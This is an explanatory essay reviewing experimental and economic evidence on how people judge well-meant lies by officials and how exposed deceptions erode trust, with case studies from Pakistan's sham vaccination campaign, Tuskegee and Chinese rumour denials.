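Receivers rated the Sender's moral character from 1 to 7. Senders who had to guess what would benefit the Receiver scored 3.67 if they lied and 5.40 if they told the truth. When the benefit was beyond dispute, liars scored 4.70 and truth-tellers 4.50. That difference is too small to mean much, although Receivers felt happier after the lie. Lying on a guess also lowered ratings when the prizes were two different gambles, and when they were gift cards for McDonald's and the upmarket grocer Whole Foods. The researchers varied which prize went with the lie, so people weren't just objecting to one of the prizes.

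To test whether people were just annoyed at missing the prize they wanted, Lupoli and his co-authors asked 223 people beforehand whether they would rather have $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Lying lowered people's satisfaction with the prize by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and by about as much among those who got their preferred prize. The prize itself mattered more, though, since people who got their preferred prize through a lie were, if anything, more satisfied than people who got the other one honestly.

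The researchers also asked why Receivers thought badly of paternalistic liars, and found three reasons:

- Receivers doubted that the Sender was trying to do what was best for them.
- They felt that the Sender had violated their autonomy.
- They thought the Sender had guessed their preferences wrongly.

Doubt about the Sender's intentions accounted for much more of the low ratings than the other two factors. This is a little surprising, because philosophers who object to paternalistic lies usually stress autonomy. Many Receivers apparently objected because they didn't believe the lie was well meant, rather than because they resented a well-meant intrusion.

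Receivers may have been too suspicious. In a pilot study with 148 people playing as Senders, the 44 who lied tended to agree that they had chosen the message they thought was best for the Receiver. But to the Receiver, the lie had swapped one prize for another that was about as good, for no obvious reason. An official who lies to prevent deaths has a much better reason to give. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly people would react to a noble lie, unless explaining the reason makes little difference.

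### Does it help to explain?

Liars who explained their good intentions were rated as slightly more moral than liars who didn't, but they lost about as much money. In a study of 528 people, some Senders added a personal message: "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Receivers rated the moral character of liars who sent it at 4.74, compared with 4.31 for liars who didn't. The message did not put Receivers in a better mood. They could take away up to $10 of a bonus that the Sender might win, and on average they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from truth-tellers.

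Another study used stories instead of a game. It asked 388 people to imagine that a friend, a colleague or a doctor had lied to them. In the doctor's story, the reader's husband or wife was dying, and the doctor falsely held out hope of an experimental treatment. Half the participants read that the liar knew from earlier conversations what they would want, and they rated the liar 4.54 on average. The other half read that the subject had never come up, and their average rating was 3.99. In this second group, an explanation raised the average only from 3.89 to 4.08. Finding out in advance what people would want to hear therefore improved ratings more than explaining the lie afterwards, which supports Bok's demand for prior consent.

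The last study came closest to testing a noble lie. Participants imagined a local official telling a public meeting that there was no security threat to their city, despite knowing of substantial evidence for one. Some participants also read the official's private thoughts, that the public could do nothing about the threat and would be better off not worrying. Although these participants knew the motive for certain, they rated the official at 3.65, below the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants who weren't told the motive gave a rating of 3.27. The study had no honest official for comparison, so it can't show how much of the low ratings was due to the lie.

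Real officials can't show the public their intentions. Like the Senders, they can only say that they meant well, as Fauci did about the mixed message on masks.

### Why people like a simple rule

Most people approve of some lies, yet many say that honesty is the best policy. Jensen, Levine and colleagues tried to explain why in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*. They started from Levine's earlier work on when people think a lie is right. About 67% of people in one study thought it more ethical to lie if the truth would hurt and the listener could do nothing useful with it. When the listener could use a hurtful truth, 89% thought it more ethical to tell it. Health warnings are usually of this second kind. Someone who learns that a tablet can tear tendons may be upset, but can decide not to take it.

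In their own first experiment, 199 people considered an employee who is about to give a presentation in an ill-fitting suit and asks a colleague how it looks. If the employee had no other suit to change into, 55% thought the colleague should lie. If there was another suit, 78% thought the colleague should tell the truth. When participants didn't know whether there was another suit, 58% said the colleague should just tell the truth. Only 29% thought the most ethical choice was to ask about another suit first, though that would seem sensible given how much the answer affected people's judgments.

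The researchers then tested how people treat someone who behaves like this. In a new coin game, 240 participants learned about a player who could either report the result truthfully straight away or first find out whether the truth would help or hurt a partner. They then guessed how much money was in a jar and received advice from that player. They moved their guesses 68% of the way towards the advice if the player had told the truth without checking, and 52% of the way if the player had checked.

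Participants seem to have worried that someone who checks the consequences might tell harmful lies. They greatly overestimated this danger. In another experiment, observers put the chance that a player who checked would tell a lie that hurt their partner at 25%. Of the 78 real players who checked and found that the truth would help their partner, one lied. Most players, 154 of 189, chose to see the consequences before reporting the coin.

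A final experiment, with 770 people, removed the danger. Some players who checked also committed in advance to making whichever report would earn their partner $5 instead of losing them $2, and a computer carried out the decision. Participants rated these players 5.34 out of 7, as highly as those who always told the truth. Without the commitment, players who checked scored 4.69 and those who always told the truth scored 5.41.

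This gives some support to Thompson's proposal that governments disclose the rules under which they deceive. People may accept a policy of helpful lies if they are certain it will never produce a harmful one. But a health agency has no computer to enforce its promise, and the public won't agree on what counts as help as readily as players agree that $5 is better than a loss.

Politicians also have a reason not to disclose such rules. As Jensen and colleagues report, Huppert and colleagues (2023) found that people were more willing to trust and vote for someone who said lying is never acceptable than for someone who said it sometimes is, even when both lied. An official who admits she would deceive the public in an emergency may therefore lose support to a rival who falsely promises total honesty.

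### True statements that mislead

Officials who want to avoid lying can palter instead, misleading people with true statements, but this may not protect them if people find out. *Artful Paltering* (Todd Rogers and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly about negotiations. People who paltered tended to defend themselves by saying that their statements were true, but the people they misled cared about the false impression. Targets judged paltering most harshly when it answered a direct question. This suggests that the director would cause more resentment by saying that most people feel perfectly well in answer to a question about tendons than by saying it unprompted. However, negotiators usually mislead for their own gain, so people might be more forgiving of an official who paltered to protect them.

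Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paltering paper, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies. In 2023, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada challenged the data in four of her papers, but not in this one. It is still reasonable to give it less weight until other teams have repeated its main results.

### From pairs of strangers to a whole public

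Emma Levine co-wrote the other three papers, which share many methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Most participants were Americans recruited online or through university laboratories, and they gave their judgements within minutes of learning about the lie. The exact percentages would probably change with a different game, and even more so in a pandemic. The difference between liking someone and believing them is more likely to carry over. It doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, because a lie told for good reasons is still evidence that the person lies.

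Other results probably make noble lies look better than they would in practice. Levine and Schweitzer point out that their participants knew exactly what the liar intended and what the lie achieved. They cite an earlier study in which some lies told to help others, such as a lie to a medical patient, seemed unkind to people and damaged trust. When an official's lie comes out, people may argue for years about the motive, and those who already disliked the official will tend to assume the worst.

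In the tablet shortage, the lie helps nurses at the expense of the people who believe it. None of these experiments tested a lie like that. The observers who trusted a kind liar had lost nothing because of the lie. A man who went without a tablet because the agency called it useless, and then caught the fever, is more like the Receivers whose Sender chose to leave them with nothing.

A public is also much more varied than a single Receiver. Lupoli and his co-authors treat a lie as more paternalistic the less the liar knows about what the other person wants. As Director argued, a government knows much less than a friend does about what any one person wants. Its lies will therefore nearly always be paternalistic towards some listeners, even when they benefit the average one.

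In the coin game, the researchers told each Receiver exactly how much the lie had earned them, but people helped by a public health agency's lie may not know it. Mainly the people it harmed can identify themselves. Suppose a million people take the fever tablet after hearing that it has no serious side effects. About 2,000 of them avoid severe illness, but nobody can tell which 2,000, because most people who took the tablet would have stayed well anyway. About 1,000 tear a tendon, and most of them will have a good idea of what caused it once the lie comes out.

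## Why does one exposed lie weaken an institution's other statements?

Suppose the lie about torn tendons has come out, and the health agency now announces that a new vaccine is safe. Even if this is true, people have to allow for the possibility that the agency would have said the same about a dangerous vaccine, so the announcement is weaker evidence than it would have been before. We can calculate how much weaker with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

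### What a suspicious listener learns from "safe"

Suppose everyone considers an agency honest, and its product tests are right 90% of the time. Before hearing from the agency, a listener thinks a product is as likely to be safe as not. Out of 100 safe products and 100 unsafe ones, the agency correctly calls 90 of the safe ones safe and mistakenly calls 10 of the unsafe ones safe. Of the 100 products it calls safe, 90 are, so a listener who hears "safe" should be 90% confident.

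Now suppose that, because of the lie, she thinks the agency says "safe" 30% of the time whatever its tests found. It would then call 93 of the safe products safe, 63 by honestly reporting its tests and 30 regardless of the results. It would also call 37 of the unsafe products safe, 7 by mistake and 30 regardless of the results. Only 93 of the 130 products it calls safe are safe, so her confidence in a "safe" verdict should be 93/130, or about 72%.

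The word "unsafe" is as reliable as before, because an agency that lies to reassure people has no reason to say it unless its tests point that way. The agency calls 63 unsafe products and 7 safe ones "unsafe", so a listener who hears the word should still be 90% sure that the product is unsafe.

| How often the listener thinks the agency says "safe" regardless | Her confidence that a product is safe after "safe" | Her confidence that it is unsafe after "unsafe" |
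|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 90% |
| 10% of the time | 83% | 90% |
| 30% of the time | 72% | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 63% | 90% |
| Always | 50% | The agency never says it |

The main harm of a reassuring lie is therefore that people stop believing true reassurance. Someone who wants to be 80% sure before having a vaccine would accept it on the honest agency's word but refuse the same vaccine on the suspected agency's word, even though that agency is telling the truth. If she then dies of the disease, her death is one of the later deaths, *L*, in the earlier break-even calculation.

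An honest mistake does much less damage than a lie. The listener already expected the agency to be wrong one time in ten, so one wrong answer hardly surprises her, but she learns from a lie that the agency doesn't always report what it finds. *How online misinformation works* (2025) cites evidence that lies and honest mistakes affect a speaker's reputation differently. It also notes that gossip spreads reputations quickly, so a lie can change the beliefs of people who never heard the original statement. They may also come to distrust other organisations, as some Pakistani parents did after American intelligence ran a sham vaccination campaign.

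In practice, the listener may not know which way the agency leans, as she does in the example. Officials who play down masks one month to save them for nurses might exaggerate their value the next month to get people to wear them. If she thinks the agency ignores its findings 30% of the time, but is as likely to say "unsafe" as "safe" when it does, either word leaves her 78% confident that it is true. Reassurance then loses less of its force than in the example, but warnings lose some too. A 2024 post on the economics site Econlib calls this a kind of "signal extraction problem". Once people know that officials choose their words for effect, they have to ask whether officials believe each announcement, are overstating their confidence in it, or think something else entirely.

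An agency that lies for the public's good has a possible motive to lie about almost anything it announces. By contrast, if a salesman lies about a car to earn his commission, you can still trust his directions to the station, because he earns nothing by misleading you about them. The agency can reply that it lied only because of an extraordinary emergency. People who believe this have little reason to doubt its routine advice, but they would have reason to doubt what it says in the next emergency.

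### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. The classic analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert knows some quantity, and a listener will act on what the expert says about it. Both know that the expert would like the listener to act as though the quantity were somewhat higher or lower than it is. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert then can't convey the exact figure, only which of several bands it falls in. The closer the two sides' aims are, the more the listener can learn.

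For example, a risk might be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the agency might want people to act as though it were 10 points lower, so that they don't panic. If people took its figures literally, it would announce 40 when the risk was 50. But people who knew this would add 10 to whatever it announced. The agency would then have to announce 30, people would learn to add 20, and eventually the figures would mean nothing.

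Two words can still work, "low" for risks below 70 and "high" for risks above it. People who hear "low" act as though the risk were 35, the middle of that range, and people who hear "high" act as though it were 85. If the risk is exactly 70, the agency wants people to act as though it were 60. Both responses are 25 points away from that, so the agency doesn't mind which word it uses. "Low" brings people closer to what the agency wants when the risk is below 70, and "high" does when it is above 70, so the agency has no reason to misuse either word.

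In the standard version of the model, where the cost of an error grows with its square, an agency with a 10-point bias can convey at most two bands. With a 2-point bias it could convey up to five, and with a bias of 25 points or more, nothing it says is informative. In the 10-point case, the reassuring word is also the vaguer one, since "low" covers 70 points and "high" only 30, much as "safe" became less informative in the first example and "unsafe" did not.

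In this model, people know what the agency wants and discount its statements accordingly, so its bias fools nobody and only makes those statements less useful to both the public and the agency. A noble lie works only on people who don't know the motive behind it, and exposing the lie reveals that motive. After Fauci explained that he had raised his herd immunity figure partly because of polls, a careful listener could reasonably take "85%" to mean little more than "most people".

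Real officials can usually convey more than the model allows, because journalists and other scientists can check some of their statements, and an agency that expects to speak again next year has a reputation to protect.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items would change their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as a report that the plant had falsified its records, lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle. He thought bad events are more noticeable than good ones and people find bad news more believable. He also thought distrust tends to last because people avoid those they distrust, and so never find out if those people have improved.

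It can be rational for an exposed lie to reduce trust more than an accurate statement raises it. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that an agency is honest and a 20% chance that it shades the truth. Outside checkers judge 30% of statements misleading if the agency shades the truth, and 1% if it is honest, because they occasionally mistake an honest error for a lie. If a statement passes the check, her confidence that the agency is honest rises only to 85%, since agencies that shade the truth also pass most checks. If the statement fails, her confidence falls to about 12%, and the agency would then have to pass ten checks in a row to bring it back to 80%.

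The result also depends on how much she trusted the agency beforehand. The same failed check would have lowered her confidence to 77% if she had started out 99% sure that the agency was honest, and to 3% if she had started out 50% sure.

Later surveys support both halves of this account. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and, like Slovic, found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply. People's reactions depended on both whether the news was good or bad and how much they already trusted the industry, and existing trust tended to persist. An exposed lie may therefore have little effect on an institution's firmest supporters and mainly reduce trust among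 people who were already unsure. However, these surveys measured what people said about their trust, which does not always match how they act.

### False alarms

Researchers have studied how people behave after mistaken warnings, especially tornado warnings. Forecasters have long feared that too many false alarms will lead people to ignore real warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. The forecasters aren't lying, so these studies show how honest errors affect people's responses to later warnings.

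*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The study had no data on whether people had ignored the warnings.

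In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done in response to a tornado warning within the past month. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. Yet they didn't seem to know that false alarms were common where they lived. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's beliefs about how common false alarms were also didn't predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, with good reason, since it's unclear how false alarms could discourage people who hadn't noticed them.

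A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents guessed on average that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual share of false alarms in their counties didn't predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, though 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings.

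People are poor judges of their own future behaviour, so the 58% is weak evidence. The county ratios were also rough, because the average respondent's county had only about 13 warnings in five years, and rough measurements tend to hide real effects. On the other hand, Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures could reflect some unmeasured difference between the places they compared. False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but the effect is much weaker than the fable of the boy who cried wolf would suggest.

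One reason may be that most people don't blame forecasters for trying. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people felt more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Some of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a justified warning that didn't come true. Others called it an unjustified warning, and a few described it as being lied to. A family that spends an hour in the cellar for nothing will probably forgive a forecaster who was unsure, but they would be less forgiving if they learned that the forecaster had known there was no tornado and wanted them to practise.

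A reassuring lie is more like a failure to warn of a tornado than a false alarm, because people stay where they are and the danger comes. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied both kinds of error in *False Alarms and Missed Events*. According to Trainor and colleagues' summary of the results, both reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less inclined to act on a hypothetical future warning.

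Repeated false alarms can do more harm. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the evacuation siren sounded falsely several times. One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. She faces the same choice as the Blue player in Levine and Schweitzer's Rely-or-Verify game, but Blue pays 50 cents to verify, while she would lose time to escape a flood. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be transparent about such errors, on the grounds that transparency can reduce scepticism about both the message and its source.

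Fear of a bad reputation can also distort warnings before anyone issues them. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) presents a mathematical model of an agency that faces one threat after another. In the model, an agency whose information people doubt plays down a threat to protect what remains of its reputation. One with a very good reputation sometimes exaggerates, and only an agency in between reports everything it knows. If real agencies behave this way, one that loses its reputation by lying may become less willing to give honest warnings, even though people would still believe them.

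### Can an institution win trust back?

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) compared people whose partner had only treated them badly with people whose partner had also lied to them. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game like Levine and Schweitzer's, in which $6 became $18 if they passed it to the partner. The partner was a script that returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round, and participants learned its choice even when they had kept the money. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received notes in which the partner promised to return $12.

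Among people who received no further messages, some had been lied to and others had a partner who was greedy without lying. In the third round, before the partner had returned anything, the two groups were about equally likely to pass the money. Trust then largely recovered among people who hadn't been lied to, but returned more slowly among those who had. By the sixth round, after both groups had seen the partner behave well three times in a row, people who had been lied to were about 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that a gap of 37 points would remain in the long run, and they conclude that trust harmed by deception "never fully recovers". That is a strong claim to base on seven rounds between strangers, but the gap did grow when one might have expected it to shrink.

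Before the third round, some participants received a promise that the partner would always return $9. This raised the share who passed the money by 58 points among those who had not been lied to, but by only about 7 points among those who had. The Bayesian example suggests that this is because a promise to behave is itself a reassurance, and people have less reason to believe one from someone who has just broken two. The promise made no lasting difference to either group, because after a few rounds people could judge the partner by what it did.

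An apology without a promise had no significant effect. But the apology read, in part, "I'm very sorry I tried taking so much", so the partner apologised for being greedy without mentioning the lies, explaining them or offering anything back. An agency that said it was sorry for any confusion about tendons would be making much the same apology. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012), a later experiment with a similar game, found that an apology's effect depended on whether a promise came with it.

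An institution accused of lying may also be tempted to deny it. Schweitzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Kim and colleagues (2004), in which people watched a job candidate respond to an accusation of having filed an incorrect tax return. They trusted her more if she apologised when accused of incompetence, but more if she denied the accusation when it was of dishonesty. This makes sense, because someone who admits a mistake may learn from it, while someone who admits a lie confirms that she is willing to lie. But Kim and colleagues also found that an apology worked better than a denial if evidence of guilt came out afterwards. A public agency's emails and diaries may one day be published, so a false denial could later be exposed as a second lie.

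All these experiments are about individuals, and the lies in *Promises and lies* were selfish. A well-meant lie might be easier to forgive, though in Levine and Schweitzer's experiments people who liked a kind liar were still less willing to rely on the liar's word. The game was also too favourable to recovery in one way, because everyone in it saw the partner's good behaviour, while a person who stops reading an agency's advice won't notice that it has become accurate. But unlike a partner in the game, an agency can replace the officials who lied, publish its test results, and let outsiders correct it in public.

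The responses of Slovic's students suggest that the last of these could matter most. The only good-news item that greatly increased their trust in the nuclear plant described a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. The managers didn't have to convince anyone of their honesty, because people who doubted them could rely on the board. A health agency that had lied about tendons could give its trial data to an independent panel with the power to publish corrections. People who no longer believed the agency when it called a vaccine safe would then have a reason to believe the panel.

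## What happened after real official deceptions came out?

In most of the experiments on lying, the victim lost a dollar or two to a stranger. Economists have also studied what happened after two real official deceptions came out. In Pakistan, the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign that used children to look for a terrorist. In Alabama, American health officials left men with syphilis untreated for decades to see what the disease would do to them. Neither lie was small or meant to help the people deceived, so these cases are a poor guide to how much harm a well-meant lie would do, but they are among the few in which researchers could measure what people did afterwards. An experiment in China tested a milder lie, an official denial of a true rumour.

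### A vaccination campaign run by spies

In the summer of 2010, the CIA began to suspect that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston that year. So it recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired junior health workers to vaccinate the city's children against hepatitis B. The workers knew nothing about the spying, and Pakistan's health authorities had not agreed to the campaign.

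The team started in a poor neighbourhood in March 2011, then moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether she collected any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July. As far as anyone knows, the vaccine was safe, but the team lied about why they were offering it.

The Pakistani Taliban already claimed that polio vaccination was a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. Once they had proof that at least one vaccination campaign had been a cover for something else, they stepped up their propaganda. A religious ruling they issued in June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and gave Afridi as the example.

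### How far vaccination fell

It is hard to tell how many parents this put off. Vaccination rates might have changed after July 2011 anyway, for instance because clinics improved or the economy got worse, and districts where the Taliban are popular may always have had lower rates. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) therefore compares how much rates changed after July 2011 in districts with more and less Taliban support, a method called difference-in-differences.

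As an invented example, suppose vaccination falls from 50% to 48% in a district with few Taliban sympathisers, and from 40% to 28% in a district with many. The first district's fall of 2 percentage points is an estimate of how much vaccination would have fallen in the second anyway, from 40% to 38%. The remaining 10 points are the estimated effect of having more sympathisers when the news came out. Since 10 is about 26% of 38, this effect can also be described as a 26% fall in vaccination.

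Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a government household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. Most children who got the polio vaccine had their first dose within three months of birth, so parents of children born early in 2011 had mostly decided whether to vaccinate before the news, while parents of children born after July 2011 had to decide after it. To measure sympathy for the Taliban, they used each district's vote for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election, which won only 3% of the national vote but more than 20% in some districts.

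They found that vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts with very strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to districts with very weak support (the 10th). Like the 26% in the example, these are percentages of the vaccination rate, not percentage points.

The method works only if rates in the two kinds of district would have followed the same path without the news. That seems likely, because the rates showed no sign of diverging among children born before it. The result also held up when the researchers allowed for mothers' education, access to health services and armed conflict. Vaccinators had not stopped visiting the areas where the Taliban were popular, since official records show no relative drop in vaccination drives there. The Taliban began killing health workers only in July 2012, when the youngest children in the main sample were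 being born, and the survey did not cover the tribal region with the worst violence.

Parents seem to have lost confidence in formal medicine as well as vaccines. In districts with more Islamist support, they became less likely to take a sick child to a formal medical worker and more likely to try a spiritualist, a homeopath or a chemist. Those districts also had more polio cases afterwards, though this evidence is weaker because it covers only four separate years.

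Comparing districts can't show how the ruse affected Pakistan as a whole, because the comparison would miss any fall in vaccination that was the same in every district. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination looked much the same before and after July 2011, so news of the ruse by itself seems to have changed little there.

### Why the Taliban mattered

Pakistan's newspapers and television channels covered the ruse widely, while generally supporting vaccination. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings for news, rather than where they followed mainstream news. The fall was also larger where more people both got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban. Learning about the ruse may therefore not have been enough to put parents off. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes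 from a 2013 survey, and by then the affair might have changed whom people listened to.

Vaccination also fell further among girls than boys, probably because some parents had come to believe the Taliban's rumour that the polio vaccine would sterilise girls in particular. The story about spies gave parents no reason to treat their daughters differently, and a shortage of vaccinators would have affected both sexes.

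*The Guardian* had confirmed that one vaccination campaign was a cover for spying, but had reported nothing to support that rumour. Parents can't easily test a vaccine themselves, though, so they have to judge claims about it by who makes them, and the Taliban had just turned out to be partly right. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that a group with a motive to spread mistrust can magnify the damage from an event like this.

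A well-meant lie could give such a group the same opportunity. Suppose campaigners tell people that the fever tablet tears tendons, causes infertility and contains a tracking device. The health agency denies all three claims, and then a leak shows it knew that the tablet tears tendons. Its other two denials are still true, but people now have less reason to believe them and more reason to listen to the campaigners. Some people may forgive the agency because it meant well, but the campaigners were still right about the tendons.

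This makes the harm from exposure even harder to predict. The number of later deaths, *L* in the break-even calculation, depends partly on whether anyone is ready to build a campaign around the lie, and officials may not know this when they tell it. If an agency published the tendon figures itself, its opponents could still exaggerate them, but they couldn't show that it had hidden them.

In Pakistan, too, the lie harmed people who hadn't told it. The CIA had deceived parents without the consent of the country's health authorities, yet Pakistani vaccinators lost the parents' trust. By one count, the Taliban's campaign of violence killed seventy health workers, although the Taliban had opposed vaccination before the ruse and might have attacked them anyway. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that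 the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

Vaccination recovered somewhat, as the effect was smaller among children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying books and phone videos that explained why vaccines were acceptable in Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this may be why trust returned, but they can't rule out that people would have forgotten the affair anyway. If the religious leaders made the difference, parents were relying on someone they already trusted, much as Slovic's students relied on a citizens' board to watch over a nuclear plant.

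### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) describes how the study enrolled 399 men in the late stages of the disease and offered them free medical care. The doctors said they were treating the men for "bad blood", but they wanted to see how syphilis developed without treatment. They withheld penicillin after it became available. By the time the study ended, 28 of the men had died directly of syphilis, 40 of their wives had caught it, and 19 of their children had been born with it.

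The researchers lied to their patients but not to other doctors. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that they published updates on their findings in a medical journal during the study. The study ended only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Doctors who hid cancer diagnoses also discussed the practice openly in their journals. A profession can therefore know about a deception for years without protecting the people being deceived.

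The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker tried to measure how the exposure affected other Black men. They added a third comparison to the two that Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used. They compared health and the use of medical care before and after 1972, between older Black men and other groups, and between places closer to Macon County and those farther away. The effects of a new federal health programme that helped everyone equally would cancel out, as would the effects of anything that affected older Black men equally across the country.

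"Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men" found that the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study was correlated with more mistrust of medicine among older Black men, fewer visits to doctors and hospitals, and more deaths. The paper estimates that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years, or about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

### The dispute over the estimate

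Carroll (2016), in *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?*, called Alsan and Wanamaker's research impressive. They had allowed for people moving house, for example, and had repeated the analysis with the centre in other states, which mostly gave different results. But he doubted that they had shown cause and effect. He was bothered most that they found the effect in Black men but not in Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker suggested that childbirth had brought women into contact with doctors and so built up trust. Carroll replied that a woman can have a baby and still distrust doctors enough to avoid screening years later, and he found it hard to believe that Black men and women hadn't shared their fears with each other.

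His doubt is reasonable but not decisive. All the patients in the study were men, so other men may have identified with them more easily.

Carroll also pointed out that a circle drawn around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black patients might have had worse care for many reasons. A long history of bad care can't explain the result by itself, because it would also have affected the figures before 1972. A rival explanation would have to involve something that changed in the South around then and affected older Black men more than anyone else. *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, also warns that some other event around 1972 could have produced the pattern.

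The most serious challenge came from Robert Kaestner, who reexamined the data in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), published in Econ Journal Watch, which publishes critiques of economic research. He accepts that the study could plausibly have made Black Americans distrust doctors, but concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on "unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty empirical methods" and have no credible evidence that the study's public exposure raised Black men's death rate.

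The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. Men could have lost as much as 1.5 years of life by 1980 from seeing doctors less only if the care they missed was very effective. News of the study quite likely made some Black men avoid doctors, but the 1.5-year figure is too uncertain to use as a measure of the harm an exposed deception does.

More recent evidence has a similar weakness. *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* (Baggett, 2024) describes research that found that Black people living closer to Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Comparing neighbours removes some of the differences between places, but nearly fifty years had passed since the Tuskegee study was exposed, and Black residents of that part of Alabama had other reasons to distrust officials.

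Even if Alsan and Wanamaker's figure is right, it doesn't isolate the effect of lying. The doctors also let the men go without penicillin, and a Black man who read about it in 1972 could have decided that doctors didn't care whether he lived. In the experiments' terms, he would have lost benevolence-based trust as well as integrity-based trust. An official who lies to protect people gives them much less reason to doubt her goodwill.

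People also sometimes avoid medical care when nobody has lied to them. In a village in northern India, vaccination fell after two mothers died in labour. Jishnu Das and Saumya Das, who studied the case, thought parents might have stopped trusting the midwife who recommended the vaccines. So when vaccination falls after a scandal, people may be reacting partly to the harm, whether or not anyone lied.

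### False denials in China

In late 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a disease that looked like SARS. Chinese officials reprimanded him for spreading rumours. He died of COVID-19 a few weeks later, and the government eventually declared him a martyr. In *When "Fake News" Becomes Real*, Wang and Huang (2021) ran an experiment on how Chinese citizens react when the authorities deny something that proves true.

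Their rumour, about a government policy on car registration, was much less dramatic. One group read only the rumour, another read that the government had denied it, and a third learned of the denial and that the rumour had then turned out to be true.

People who read the denial believed the rumour less than people who had seen only the rumour. But people who also saw proof that the rumour was true believed the rumour more and the denial less. Big Think's *Study* reports that they were also slightly less satisfied with the government's handling of car registration.

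Three weeks later, the researchers went back to the people who had seen the denial proved false, and also recruited some new participants. Both groups read a new rumour and an official denial of it. Those who had seen the earlier denial proved false were much less likely to believe the new one, and were also less satisfied with the government. The Bayesian account of lost credibility predicts this, since a denial is a kind of reassurance. Three weeks is not long, but the effects of political advertisements often fade within days.

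The follow-up is weaker evidence than the original experiment because it compared returning participants with new ones, and people who agree to take a second survey may differ in other ways, such as being more interested in politics. The new rumour may also have reminded people of the old one. Wang and Huang suggest that people are especially likely to doubt a denial that resembles one they have seen proved false, so the result doesn't show that they would also doubt a flood warning, for example.

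This case is the closest of the three to a noble lie. A city that plans to restrict new cars might deny it to keep people from rushing to register cars before the rule starts, much as a health agency might call a tablet useless to keep people from buying up the supply. But an official might also deny an unpopular policy just to avoid criticism, and the public usually can't tell which motive he had.

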